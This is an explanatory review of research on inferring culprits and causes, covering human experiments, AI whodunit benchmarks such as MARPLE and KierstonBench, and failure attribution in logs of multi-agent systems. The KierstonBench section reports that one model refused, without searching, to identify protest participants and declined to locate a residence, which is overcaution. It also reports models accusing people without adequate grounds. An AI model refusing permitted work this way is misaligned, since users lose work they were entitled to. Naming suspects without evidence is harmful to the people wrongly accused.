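The most detailed evidence about how people search for an explanation comes from Plinko, the adult version of the falling-ball task. A ball falls from one of three holes at the top of a box and bounces off obstacles on the way down. Participants see where it landed and choose the hole they think it fell from. The problem has the same form as inferring which agent caused an outcome, with holes in place of agents.

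In *Looking into the past* (2022), Beller, Xu and colleagues gave 150 of these puzzles to 30 people and recorded their choices, response times and eye movements. They compared two models that both simulate the ball's fall, with random errors in the angle of the drop and the strength of each bounce. The *uniform sampler* runs the same number of simulations for every hole. The *sequential sampler* runs one at a time, always from the hole $h$ with the highest value of

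$$U(h) = p(x \mid h) + \omega H(h).$$

Here $p(x \mid h)$ is the model's current estimate of how likely a ball from hole $h$ is to land at the observed place $x$. $H(h)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the predicted landing places are spread, and $\omega$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The model therefore tries holes that look promising or whose results it can't yet predict. It stops when its confidence in one hole is high enough.

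In one example, the model begins with the hole closest to where the ball landed. A simulated ball from that hole bounces elsewhere, so the model lowers the probability of that hole and tries another, which better explains where the ball landed.

Both models had correlations of slightly over 0.9 with people's choices, so we cannot tell from the choices alone which process people use. The sequential sampler, which does more work on harder puzzles, better predicted how long people took, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.23 for the uniform sampler. Much of that correlation came from a group of very easy puzzles that people and the sequential sampler both solved quickly. Without that group, the sequential sampler's correlation was 0.37, which was still higher than the uniform sampler's.

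The sequential sampler also predicted people's eye movements better than the uniform sampler did. People looked mostly at obstacles that the ball would have hit if it had come from a plausible hole, and ignored some that it would have hit only from an implausible one. Beller and colleagues turned the gaze records into heat maps and measured how far each model's predicted map would have to shift to match the human one. The average distance was 49 for the sequential sampler, 65 for the uniform sampler, and 71 for a baseline that used only the positions of visible objects, with no simulation.

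This is good evidence that people spend more effort on promising explanations. It is weaker evidence about the order in which people consider explanations, because each heat map combines all the participants and all their time on the puzzle. People who glanced at every hole and then concentrated on one could produce much the same map as people who began with the best candidate.

*Multimodal inference through mental simulation* (Beller, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the task to sound. Some participants heard the ball hit the obstacles while a cover hid the box, and then saw where the ball had landed. Others heard the same sounds but never saw the ball's final position. The sequential approach accounted well for participants' judgements and eye movements across these kinds of evidence.

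The 2025 paper also shows that people's simulations can be wrong in a consistent direction. When participants knew which hole the ball came from and had to predict where it would land, they missed by an average of 62 pixels in a box 600 pixels wide. They tended to underestimate how far the ball would travel after a bounce. Running more mental simulations wouldn't correct this error, because every simulation would contain it. Beller and colleagues could match people's predictions only by making their model's physics imperfect in a similar way.

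### Working backwards from blame

People often learn about an event from someone else's judgment of it. If we hear that a defender is to blame for a football team's defeat, we imagine a different match than if we hear that the striker is to blame. Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg, in *Who went fishing?* (2021), studied how people make such inferences.

Participants solved puzzles about three fishermen who share their earnings but can't communicate. Each fisherman must spend the day either fishing or clearing fallen trees from the road to the village, and they can sell their fish only if the road is clear. A fisherman's strength, from 1 to 3, is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can remove. Participants learned that the group had done worse than it could have, and whether each man's share of the blame was low, medium or high. They then had to fill in missing facts, such as who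 went fishing, how strong somebody was or how many trees had fallen.

Suppose one man has strength 3, the other two have strength 1 each, and all three went fishing. If the two weak men receive most of the blame, there was probably only one tree, which either of them could have removed while the strong man fished. If the strong man receives most of the blame, there were probably three trees, because the others could not have cleared the road without him. Participants usually drew these conclusions.

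Davis and colleagues tested two explanations of how people interpret blame. In the rationality model, a fisherman deserves blame for failing to do what he should have done, given what he knew. The pivotality model uses Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which depends on how close his action came to deciding the outcome. Across 36 puzzles and 50 participants, the rationality model had a correlation of 0.84 with people's answers, and the pivotality model had a correlation of 0.64. Combining the two models raised the correlation only to 0.85, with 90 percent of the weight on rationality.

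This creates a risk of error, because people don't assign blame in quite the same way. In a 2015 experiment with the same fishermen, Allen and colleagues found that people blamed a man more when a different choice by him would have prevented the bad outcome, as well as when he had chosen badly. A fisherman of strength 2 might go fishing because he reasonably expects an equally strong neighbour to clear the two trees. If the neighbour reasons the same way, the fisherman may get a lot of blame because his choice turned out to matter. Someone who hears only about the blame is likely to conclude that he made a foolish choice, when he was mostly unlucky.

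The experiment also left out motive as a source of error. Participants knew only that someone other than the fishermen had assigned the blame, so they had no reason to suspect a motive. The sample was selective too, since Davis and colleagues excluded a further 40 people who had failed attention checks.

### Suspects who expect an investigation

Real culprits may try to mislead the observer. In *Leave a trace* (2025), Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 100 people to play suspects in a snack theft by drawing a route to the fridge and back. Half were fetching a snack, and the other half were stealing a roommate's snack and knew they would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back. The thieves' return routes were about two steps longer on average, and many wandered around the kitchen to avoid leaving crumbs in an incriminating place. Their routes to the fridge, when they had no food to drop, were about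 as long as the honest group's.

The researchers' model of a thief minimises a combined cost:

$$C = w \times \text{path length} + (1 - w) \times \text{chance of accusation}.$$

The chance of accusation is the probability that a trusting detective, who assumes everybody takes an efficient route, would blame the thief. With a lower $w$, the thief will walk further to avoid suspicion. A suspicious detective can then use Bayes' rule with simulated thieves of this kind instead of efficient walkers.

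Another 100 people played the detectives. Those who knew the suspects might be covering their tracks answered more cautiously, about 10 points closer to the middle of a scale that ran 50 points to each side. Some extra caution is reasonable, because a thief who takes detours leaves crumbs in places that fit the other suspect too.

But people may not have reached this caution by imagining how a thief would think. The full model correlated at 0.93 with the suspicious detectives' answers, while a simple formula based on four distances, from each suspect to the fridge and to the crumbs, reached 0.95 and still fit better after a penalty for its extra parameters. Distances had done poorly in the rooms of Lopez-Brau and colleagues, who arranged the crumbs to defeat such shortcuts. In these apartments the distances were good clues, so the experiment can't show whether people simulated the thieves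 or relied on distances.

Teo and colleagues also calculated how likely each suspect was to be guilty if suspects walked the routes that the first group of participants had drawn. The suspicious detectives' answers correlated 0.56 with the probabilities based on the thieves' routes and 0.76 with those based on the honest routes. These detectives may have trusted the crumbs less without working out where a thief would try to leave them. But the evidence for this is thin, because the drawings covered relatively few of the possible routes and the typical error was about the same in both comparisons.

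Success in these experiments is a poor guide to how accurate people would be in a real investigation. There were only two or three possible culprits or causes, the scenes fitted on one screen, and nobody had to learn a suspect's habits over weeks or remember a long series of events. Jin and colleagues used much longer household scenes, but their human baseline consists of just two experts. Participants also faced no penalty for a wrong accusation, and Teo and colleagues suggest that higher stakes might make people reason more carefully.

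Police investigators also risk *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for a theory one already holds. An investigator who begins with the most promising suspect, as people seem to do with the holes in Plinko, might stop before properly considering the others. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, tested brief instructions meant to counter this bias. Instructions to focus on the evidence led people to propose more evidence-based next steps, and instructions to look for ways to disprove a theory led them to propose more steps that could disprove it. It is still unknown whether either approach would help investigators identify the right person more often.

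## Simulated households and other whodunit tests for machines

The crumbs and footsteps in the experiments with people came from a single short walk. MARPLE, the set of household puzzles that includes the laundry case, has much longer trajectories and tests programs as well as people.

### How MARPLE works

Jin and colleagues define ten household tasks, such as fetching a snack, feeding the dog and doing the laundry, and group them into five scenarios of two tasks each. In the main experiments, agent A always does one task and agent B always does the other. A planner breaks each task into subgoals, such as opening the laundry machine, and then into single steps and turns. The query state is a subgoal that belongs to only one of the two tasks.

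There are 50 trials, with ten room layouts for each scenario. In each trial, a program judges which agent is responsible from the starting positions alone, then again after every further tenth of the trajectory, until it can see the query state. The last judgement should be trivial, so the more interesting result is how early an observer gets the answer right. Jin and colleagues measure this as the share of the trajectory an observer must see before its probability of choosing the correct agent reaches 0.8.

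The tests compared two human experts, GPT-4 and four versions of the rollout method, which simulates each suspect's remaining steps 100 times. All four versions use vision. Some also use the sound of the agent's current action, a sentence stating the agent's next subgoal, or both.

| Observer | Share needed in familiar layouts | Share needed in new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.48 | 0.48 |
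| Simulation with vision, sound and stated intentions | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Simulation with vision and stated intentions | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Simulation with vision and sound | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Simulation with vision only | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In a 50-step trajectory, the experts would need to see 24 steps, the best simulation 29 and GPT-4 nearly 48. The experts and GPT-4 have the same figure in both columns because neither had trained on any of the layouts.

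### What each observer knew

The human experts and the simulation had very different information, so comparing their results doesn't establish that people are better at this kind of inference than programs. The experts watched both agents side by side from the first step, but they had seen only a few example trajectories beforehand, so they had to work out what each agent was trying to do. The simulation had learned each agent's policy from 5,000 past trajectories and used a perfect model of how the house works, but its vision-only version saw just the latest picture.

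Those past trajectories alone were enough to answer the question. In the laundry scenario, all of A's training trajectories end with the machine running and none of B's do, so an observer who counted them could have named A before either agent moved. The simulation instead acts out the remaining steps, and it succeeds only when so few remain that its mistakes don't lead to the wrong answer.

So the figures of 0.58 and 0.85 mostly measure how far ahead the learned policies can simulate, while the experts' 0.48 measures how long people take to recognise what somebody is doing. The same evidence might also support a better score than the simulation achieved.

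### Why GPT-4 got stuck

GPT-4 received the least information. Its prompt described the query state and the state of each agent's surroundings at two consecutive steps, as a list of objects and their relations to one another. It included nothing about earlier steps or the agents' habits.

In one trial, the task was to infer which agent picked up a plant. Halfway through, both agents were standing next to a light that was on. At that point, GPT-4 failed to choose the right agent, while the simulation reached an accuracy of 0.9 because it had learned that switching on the light always comes before picking up the plant.

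A short history can't explain GPT-4's worst failures, though. In the scenarios about who turned on the shower and who turned on the laundry machine, it did not settle on the right agent even at the end, when the latest step showed the appliance running. Jin and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it focused on changes in the agents, such as where they stood, which way they faced and what they carried. That is enough in the other three scenarios, where the responsible agent is holding an object in the query state, but turning on an appliance changes the appliance rather than the agent.

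Adding worked examples from two other trajectories improved GPT-4's answers in these scenarios but did not solve the problem. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, did worse than GPT-4 and also had trouble with changes in the environment. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are poor evidence of how a current model would do, especially one given the whole trajectory.

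### Separating distance from similarity

The easiest of the five scenarios has an average horizon of 15 steps and a similarity score of 0.19, while the laundry case has 51.3 steps and a score of 0.87. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the kinds of action in the two tasks, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rooms, the similarity score is

$$\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|} + \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}.$$

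In the laundry case, A's task uses five kinds of action: pick up, open, drop, close and switch on. B's task uses the first four. If both tasks use the same rooms, the score is 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 1, or 0.87.

Across the five scenarios, horizon and similarity have a correlation of about 0.97. Only about 6 percent of the variation in one is independent of the other, which is far too little to separate their effects with five scenarios.

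Jin and colleagues tested similarity more directly in a further experiment. They took one pair of tasks, feeding the dog and doing the laundry, and had each agent choose its own task 100, 80 or 60 percent of the time and the other agent's task otherwise. At 100 percent, the observer can tell who did the laundry from the agents' habits alone. The odds that it was the usual launderer fall to four to one at 80 percent and three to two at 60 percent, so the observer has to work out from the agents' behaviour which task each has chosen that day.

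With fully distinct agents, the vision-only simulation and the one with sound both reached an accuracy of 0.6 after about 40 percent of the trajectory. When agents chose their own task only 60 percent of the time, the version with sound needed 70 percent of the trajectory and the vision-only version needed 85 percent. The tasks were the same throughout, so longer tasks can't explain the increase. Part of the increase may occur because a policy for two tasks is harder to learn than a policy for one. These figures use an accuracy threshold of 0.6, so they aren't comparable with the shares in the table.

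The most useful comparison for distance is within trials. The vision-only simulation already has a policy for each agent's usual task and always works from a single picture, so it doesn't accumulate evidence as a trial goes on. It improves from the start of a trajectory to the end mainly because it has fewer steps left to simulate, although later pictures can also be more informative.

### Unfamiliar houses

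Jin and colleagues trained their first set of policies on 500 trajectories from each of the ten test layouts. To test the effect of surroundings, they trained a second set on one trajectory from each of 5,000 other layouts and tested it on ten new layouts. The share of the trajectory that the best simulation needed rose from 0.58 to 0.81, because its policies predicted actions less accurately in the new rooms and the errors carried through the rollouts.

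The second set had seen far more variety, so variety alone did not produce a policy that worked in every house. But this experiment varies how familiar a house is, not its size or complexity. None of the MARPLE experiments adds rooms or objects while keeping the agents and the horizon the same. The idea that a bigger house makes the culprit harder to identify therefore rests on theory, which predicts that extra routes can make identification easier or harder.

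### Sounds and stated intentions

Adding sound to vision lowered the share needed only from 0.85 to 0.80. This probably underestimates how useful sound can be, because the simulation uses a sound only to improve its guess about the first action of each rollout. Jin and colleagues describe a case where a longer recording would matter. A is in the laundry room, five steps from the machine, and B is in a bedroom 20 steps away with the door closed. A looks like the obvious suspect until the observer hears a door and a long series of footsteps. Their simulation can't use such a series, but people in the snack experiment used one to identify a suspect who had started far from the fridge.

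Stated intentions helped much more, lowering the share from 0.85 to 0.64. In the experiment with similar agents, the simulation that used stated intentions kept its performance while the others got worse, because an agent that says it will open the laundry machine has largely revealed which task it chose. The benefit was smaller in the new layouts, where the share fell from 0.92 to 0.85, perhaps because knowing that an agent wants to reach the closet is less useful when the policy can't reliably find it.

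People in real houses don't usually announce each errand. The announcements in MARPLE are also always true and come from a fixed list of sentences. A culprit who lied about its next move would probably mislead an observer in this simulation more than one who said nothing.

### Two suspects and two experts

The human score comes from two experts, which is enough to show that people can do the task early but not to estimate how well people generally do it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. There are only two suspects, the agents never interact, and only one of them could have produced the query state, so they can't block each other's way, finish each other's chores or share responsibility.

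MARPLE also gives the observer two suspects to choose between, so a random guess is right half the time. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models infer explanations, divides the task into generating possible explanations and selecting the best one. MARPLE tests only selection. Other whodunit tests include more suspects or require the observer to search for them, and researchers have run some of these on newer models.

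### Mystery novels that the models may remember

Detective stories provide harder cases. For *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) collected mystery novels and short stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and had three OpenAI models name the culprit. Gupta ran each model ten times per story and took the most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 82.7 percent and the smaller GPT-4o mini 74.1 percent.

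These scores don't show that the models worked anything out from clues. The models seem to have received whole stories, including the scene in which the detective names the culprit, so careful reading would often be enough to find the answer. Gupta says the models have probably already memorized the culprit's identity, because the books and summaries of them are all over the internet.

To test this, Gupta changed the characters' names. Swapping all the names in a story lowered accuracy noticeably, while replacing them with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood lowered it less. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, put the loss at roughly 1 to 3 percent and take it as a sign that the models had seen the originals. Such a small loss is hard to interpret, because a model could still answer correctly either by finding the answer in the final chapter or by recognising a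 famous plot despite the new names.

The labels are also less clear than they look. One of the stories is *Crime and Punishment*, in which the reader watches the murder happen early on. Another is the Sherlock Holmes story *Silver Blaze*, where the labelled culprit is John Straker, even though he is the dead man and Holmes reveals that a horse killed him in self-defence. The label identifies who was to blame rather than who performed the act, which was the horse.

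### Clues chosen by an author

Even a new story that stopped before the reveal would differ from a real investigation, because an author decides which clues the reader sees and often wants the reader to suspect the wrong person, whereas real crumbs fall where somebody happens to drop them. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) describes mathematically how an author selects clues and misleads the reader. Detective fiction has a tradition of *fair play*, in which the clues should allow a careful reader to find the culprit but the answer should still be a surprise.

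The framework includes a gullible reader, who follows the most prominent clues, and a brilliant one, who makes the best possible use of all the clues. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the gullible reader suspects the victim's stepson, who had a motive and has disappeared. The brilliant reader correctly identifies the narrator as the murderer after noticing that his account is evasive and that somebody moved a chair to hide a dictaphone, which played a recording to give him a false alibi.

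Wagner and colleagues measure how badly informed a reader is with a quantity called *cross-entropy*. If the clues so far would make the culprit certain to someone who knew everything about how such stories are written, this is simply

$$-\ln P_{\text{reader}}(\text{true culprit}).$$

With four suspects, a reader with no opinion gives each a probability of 0.25 and scores 1.39. Good detective stories deliberately mislead gullible readers, and a reader misled into giving the true culprit only 0.10 scores 2.30, which is worse than the score for having no opinion.

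When an observer applies Bayes' rule to a story, the likelihood of a clue is the chance that the author would include it, not the chance that it would arise in real life. Suppose muddy boots are four times as likely in real life if the gardener is guilty as if he is innocent, but authors mention them in 30 percent of stories where he is guilty and 60 percent of those where he is innocent. A reader who comes across the boots in a story should then halve the odds that the gardener is guilty.

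Experienced readers can learn such patterns. Wagner and colleagues point out that readers can also use an author's typical twists or the number of pages left, which a detective inside the story could not know. A language model trained on thousands of mysteries might do well in the same way, but that skill would not help it find out who turned on a laundry machine.

### Cases that are not online

Leelawat and Griffin adapted the board game *Watson & Holmes* to reduce the problem of models remembering plots. Players read an introduction to a case, visit locations to collect clues and try to answer questions such as how the victim died. The publisher doesn't release the cases online or in digital form, so models are unlikely to have trained on them.

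The test uses 11 cases with 37 questions in all. A typical case has 15 locations and about 2,900 words. The player answers every question after the introduction and again after each location, and each answer earns from 0 to 3 points. The overall score averages the final score and the mean score across all stages, so, like MARPLE, it rewards early success.

Five computer science students played every case, taking about an hour on each. They earned an hourly wage, with double pay for the best score on each case. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with a human marker 87 percent of the time, while human markers agreed with one another 89 percent of the time.

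The students averaged 1.43, and the best of them scored 1.80. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, GPT-5 scored 2.10 and another OpenAI model, o3-pro, scored 2.14. GPT-5 also reached the answer much sooner. Its mean score across all stages of a case was 1.79, close to the students' average of 1.83 at the end. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a lower bound on what the best models can do now.

GPT-5 beat all five students, who were motivated and had as much time as they wanted. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that it would beat 98 percent of people, but this is less certain because the five students have to represent everybody else. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 86 to 100 percent.

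The models lost some of their advantage in the board game's longer cases, which require a player to connect more clues, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words. But in Gupta's test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly over whole books, as one would expect if it had memorized the culprit or could find the name near the end.

GPT-5 was already ahead of the students after the introduction, before visiting any location. Its lead was larger on questions that GPT-5 itself, in thinking mode, rated as depending more on generalising from past experience. Part of the early lead may come from knowing how detective stories tend to go. If so, an observer couldn't count on the same advantage in a real house.

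### A city with 125,000 residents

Simulation avoids both problems, because nobody chooses the clues for dramatic effect and a model cannot have memorized the plot of a new incident. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) simulates Allentown, Pennsylvania, with about 125,000 artificial residents who work, shop, drive and make phone calls. The simulation first generates everyone's activities for a day, then derives the records those activities would leave, including calls, mobile network events, card payments and sightings by number-plate cameras.

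The researchers stage an incident by changing a day they have already simulated. In one scenario, a resident who owns a handgun walks to a street corner, fires and walks home. The simulation computes new movements and records for the shooter, the witnesses and the police. If another armed resident was near the corner that day, the scenario marks that person as a decoy.

The model being tested can search 15 sources, such as banks, phone companies and courts. The sources share no identifier, so the model might have to go from a number plate to a registered owner and from there to a bank account. It gets 20 minutes and no list of suspects. In the staged incidents, it can see only records from before a cutoff, which is often about ten minutes after the event.

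Scores run from −1 to 1. For a ranked list of suspects, the formula is

$$\text{score} = \max_{i \in \text{correct}} \frac{s_i}{r_i} - \min\Big(1, \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \frac{s_j}{r_j}\Big),$$

where $r$ is a name's place on the list and $s$ is the credit for how precisely the answer identifies the person, up to 1 for a Social Security number. Declining to answer scores 0. A model that gives one fully identified suspect therefore gains on average only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A second, less likely suspect always lowers the expected score.

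This rule is sensible for accusations, but it is harsh on investigators who only need leads. A detective with two suspects at 45 percent each would have a very useful lead but would score best by naming no one. The models also did not know the scoring rule. The prompt asked for a ranked list with the most likely person first, although the documentation also encouraged models to decline when the evidence was insufficient.

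Semenov and Dorofeev tested 16 models on 32 kinds of task, once each. Five of the tasks required finding an unknown perpetrator: three shootings, an explosion and an abduction. No model identified any of the perpetrators. Of the 80 attempts at these five tasks, 53 scored −1, 26 ended with the model declining to answer and one produced no answer. A score of −1 means that the right person was not on the list, so the harsh treatment of leads doesn't explain these failures.

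| Model | Tasks declined, out of 32 | Mean score, all tasks | Mean score, answered tasks | Wrong accusations in the five perpetrator tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 5 |
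| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0 |

The task is difficult partly because the city is large. With two equally likely suspects, evidence that favours one by four to one is enough for 80 percent confidence. If any of 125,000 residents could be responsible, the evidence must favour the culprit by about 125,000 to one just to reach even odds. Location records can provide much of this evidence by ruling out everyone who was elsewhere, but an investigator who mistakenly rules out the culprit cannot then reach the right answer.

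Claude Fable 5.1 made this mistake after the street-corner shooting. It kept only phones that had contacted the network during the gunfire, which excluded the shooter's phone because it had disconnected a minute earlier. Under Bayes' rule, the filter gave the shooter a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could have raised it.

Several models then ranked the remaining people by whether they owned a gun or had a criminal record. Suppose 200 people were near the corner, 40 of them own handguns, and the shooter is one of the 40. Owning a handgun then raises a person's chance of being the shooter from 0.5 percent to 2.5 percent, far from enough to accuse them. In the school shooting, the two Claude models whose searches Semenov and Dorofeev analysed ranked armed adults who had left the area as likelier suspects, but the shooter was a student who died at the scene.

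The models did much better when the prompt named the culprit. In three tasks, somebody gives the emergency services a false account, and the model has to compare it with the records. Fifteen of the 16 models identified the person who made a hoax call about an armed intruder. The caller's phone had been nowhere near the house. In another task, a man reports his partner missing, and the records show that his own phone stayed at home. Fable 5.1 found that a camera had recorded his car in the same minute, and near the same place, as her phone connected to a new mast. GPT-6 Sol also named him, but added that the camera did not show who was driving.

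The caller is guilty in all three tasks, so these successes count for somewhat less. A model that always blamed the caller would name the right person every time without checking any records. The original version of the disappearance task was also flawed because the phone left at home kept making calls, and seven of the 16 results come from that version.

An everyday task better shows how models choose among several plausible people. The model gets the records of a group meal and has to say who paid the bill. Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks, while eight models named only people who had not paid. All 16 could identify the other party to a phone call, so looking up names was not the difficulty.

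Declining to answer is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra searched phone, camera and payment records in all three shootings before concluding that they did not separate the shooter from other people nearby. That judgement about the evidence looks sound. But it refused to identify people at a protest on the grounds that political participation was too sensitive, and it made no searches before refusing. It also declined to work out where somebody lived, though most models managed to. GPT-6 Luna declined more often than any other model and was still much less accurate when it did answer.

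Some of the staged incidents may also be unsolvable, because Semenov and Dorofeev deliberately kept cases with insufficient records, such as those where the culprit left in a crowd or no camera covered the street. They compare the models with one another but not with human investigators. The 53 wrong accusations are strong evidence that many models name suspects without good grounds. The absence of any correct accusation is weaker evidence that the models are poor detectives, since a skilled human with the same records and 20 minutes might not have found the culprits either.

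## Logs of AI agent teams labelled by experts

When a team of AI agents fails at an ordinary task, nobody knows at first where it went wrong, so researchers ask experts to read the log and decide. They then test whether a language model reaches the same decision. Expert labels aren't needed in a simulated house, where researchers know who started the laundry machine because they gave each agent its task.

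### How the experts labelled Who&When

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks are questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In 126 of the failures, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a new team for the question. These logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents in which an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Most of these logs are longer, and the longest has 130 steps.

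Three experts divided the logs among them. For each failure they named one agent and one step, gave a reason, and noted whether they were unsure. They discussed the uncertain cases, which made up 15 to 30 percent of each expert's labels, until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The job took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. When a web-browsing agent failed to find a fact, for example, the expert had to visit the same websites to check whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

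The written instructions required the expert to choose an agent in every case, even if none had made an obvious mistake. If several agents had made obvious mistakes, the expert chose the one whose mistake was most serious. The paper's formal definition instead selects the earliest decisive error, which may not be the most serious mistake, so a method that applied the definition perfectly could disagree with some of the labels.

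### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the *whole-log* method, the model receives the entire log and picks an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, the model sees one more step of the log at a time and judges whether the latest step contains a mistake, stopping at the first one that it judges does. In *binary search*, the model picks the half of the log it judges to contain the decisive mistake, then repeats this within that half until one step remains.

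The table shows GPT-4o's results as percentages of logs, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the team's question.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29 | 12 | 19 | 4 |
| Whole log | 53 | 54 | 13 | 4 |
| Step by step | 31 | 34 | 20 | 8 |
| Binary search | 37 | 44 | 20 | 7 |

The paper's headline figures are 53.5 percent for the agent, using the whole-log method, and 14.2 percent for the step, using the step-by-step method. Both give the short and long logs equal weight. Random guessing, weighted the same way, scores 20.6 and 11.6 percent, so GPT-4o could often name the agent but was barely better than chance at finding the step.

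Even the comparison for agents may be too generous. A uniform guess among five agents would be right 20 percent of the time, not 12, and a guess based on how often each kind of agent fails would do better still. Chen and colleagues found that agents acting on the outside world, by browsing the web or editing code, cause about half of the failures in the TraceElephant logs, so a judge could look fairly skilled by always blaming such an agent without reading the logs.

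The whole-log method is best at naming the responsible agent because this requires comparing several agents' mistakes and what each one led to. A step-by-step judge decides before seeing the later steps, so it may pick a small mistake that the team later corrects, or blame the first agent to do something odd when another agent later does something much worse.

False alarms make this worse as logs grow. A judge that wrongly objects to 10 percent of harmless steps would reach a mistake at step 5 without stopping too early about 66 percent of the time, but a mistake at step 20 only about 14 percent of the time. Binary search has a similar weakness, because one wrong choice discards the half of the log that contains the mistake. A judge that picks the correct half 80 percent of the time would find the mistake in about 41 percent of 10-step logs, which need up to four choices, and about 17 percent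 of 130-step logs, which need up to eight.

Showing the model less of the log at a time can help it find the step, since it doesn't have to pick one detail out of a long text. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by using the whole log to name the agent and then going step by step through only that agent's actions. On the long logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9 to 12.3 percent but used almost nine times as much text as the whole-log method alone.

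Going step by step worked less well on TraceElephant, whose logs include much more text per step. GPT-4o found the right step in 28 percent of cases when given the whole log, but in only 17 percent when it went step by step. Chen and colleagues suggest that rereading the growing record at every step overwhelmed the model.

Knowing the correct answer to the team's question also helps. On the short Who&When logs, the step-by-step method found the step at fault 26 percent of the time with the answer and 15 percent without it. Developers have the answer when they test a system on known problems, but usually not when a customer's request goes wrong.

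### Long logs and early mistakes

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 58 Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. Accuracy in identifying both the agent and the step fell as the logs grew longer, and in the longest group all three methods almost always missed the right step.

Some of this fall is expected because a random guess has a one in ten chance of picking the right step in a log of 10 steps, but only a one in a hundred chance in a log of 100. Each group also contains only about 12 logs, and a team may produce a long log because the task was hard. The comparison therefore shows that long logs are difficult in practice, but not how much of the difficulty is due to length.

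Requiring the exact step may also be stricter than a developer needs. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, the whole-log method's score on the Magentic-One logs rose to 43 percent. A developer could still have to read 11 steps, but that is better than reading 130.

TraceElephant gives more direct evidence about distance. Chen and colleagues divided its Magentic-One failures into thirds by when the labelled step occurred. Their judge found the step in 8 percent of the early cases, 19 percent of the middle ones and 52 percent of the late ones. An early mistake, such as giving a subtask to the wrong agent, may look reasonable until something fails much later, whereas a late one often leaves a visible error message or contradiction. This resembles the long horizon in the laundry case, except that here the observer has all the intervening steps and must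 work out which mattered.

Errors on individual logs matter less to a developer who only wants to know which agent is usually at fault. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible in Magentic-One, although a method that always blamed that agent would have done so too.

### Results in late 2026

Newer models score considerably higher without any special method. In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reported results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic with plain prompts. The models identified the labelled step in 43 to 52 percent of short logs and 25 to 39 percent of long ones. They identified the labelled agent in 57 to 67 percent of short logs and 57 to 82 percent of long ones.

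The percentages come from tests on 63 short and 28 long logs. The best step score on the long logs, 39 percent, is therefore 11 correct answers out of 28, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 58 percent. The improvement over GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the newer models could easily be.

Other researchers have tried to give the judge a better procedure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, propose a method called CHIEF, which works in three stages:

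1. A language model divides the log into subtasks, summarises what each agent saw, thought, did and produced, and draws links showing which step used information from which earlier step.
2. For each subtask, the model writes down what success would have required. It then works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks, agents and steps that fell short.
3. The model asks whether each suspicious step introduced an error or inherited it, and whether the team later recovered. If the agents were going round in circles, it asks whether the orchestrator kept giving the same failed order or another agent kept failing to carry out good ones.

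In the sales team, this procedure should trace the false figure in the published report back through the checker to the searcher, and not stop at the writer just because the error became visible there.

When given the correct answer, CHIEF identified the labelled agent in 77 percent of short logs and 78 percent of long ones, and the labelled step in 52 percent of short logs and 29 percent of long ones. Without the answer, it identified the agent in 69 percent of short logs and 72 percent of long ones, and the step in 46 percent of short logs.

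All three stages seem to matter. With the graph alone, CHIEF named the right agent in 38 percent of long logs, compared with 50 percent for the same model reading the plain log. A graph of a long run is long and complicated, and the model can add false links to it. Adding either of the other two stages raised the score to roughly 50 percent, and the full method reached 78 percent.

CHIEF's step scores were lower when another group ran it with a different model. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 percent for CHIEF on short logs and 24 percent on long ones, compared with 45 and 33 percent for its own method, also called ReCast. That method passes the log through a language model and takes the model's internal activations at each step, rather than asking a model for a verdict. A smaller network is trained on about 1,500 other failed runs to recognise the activations that accompany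 a decisive error.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 67 | 82 | 51 | 36 |
| CHIEF, with the correct answer | 77 | 78 | 52 | 29 |
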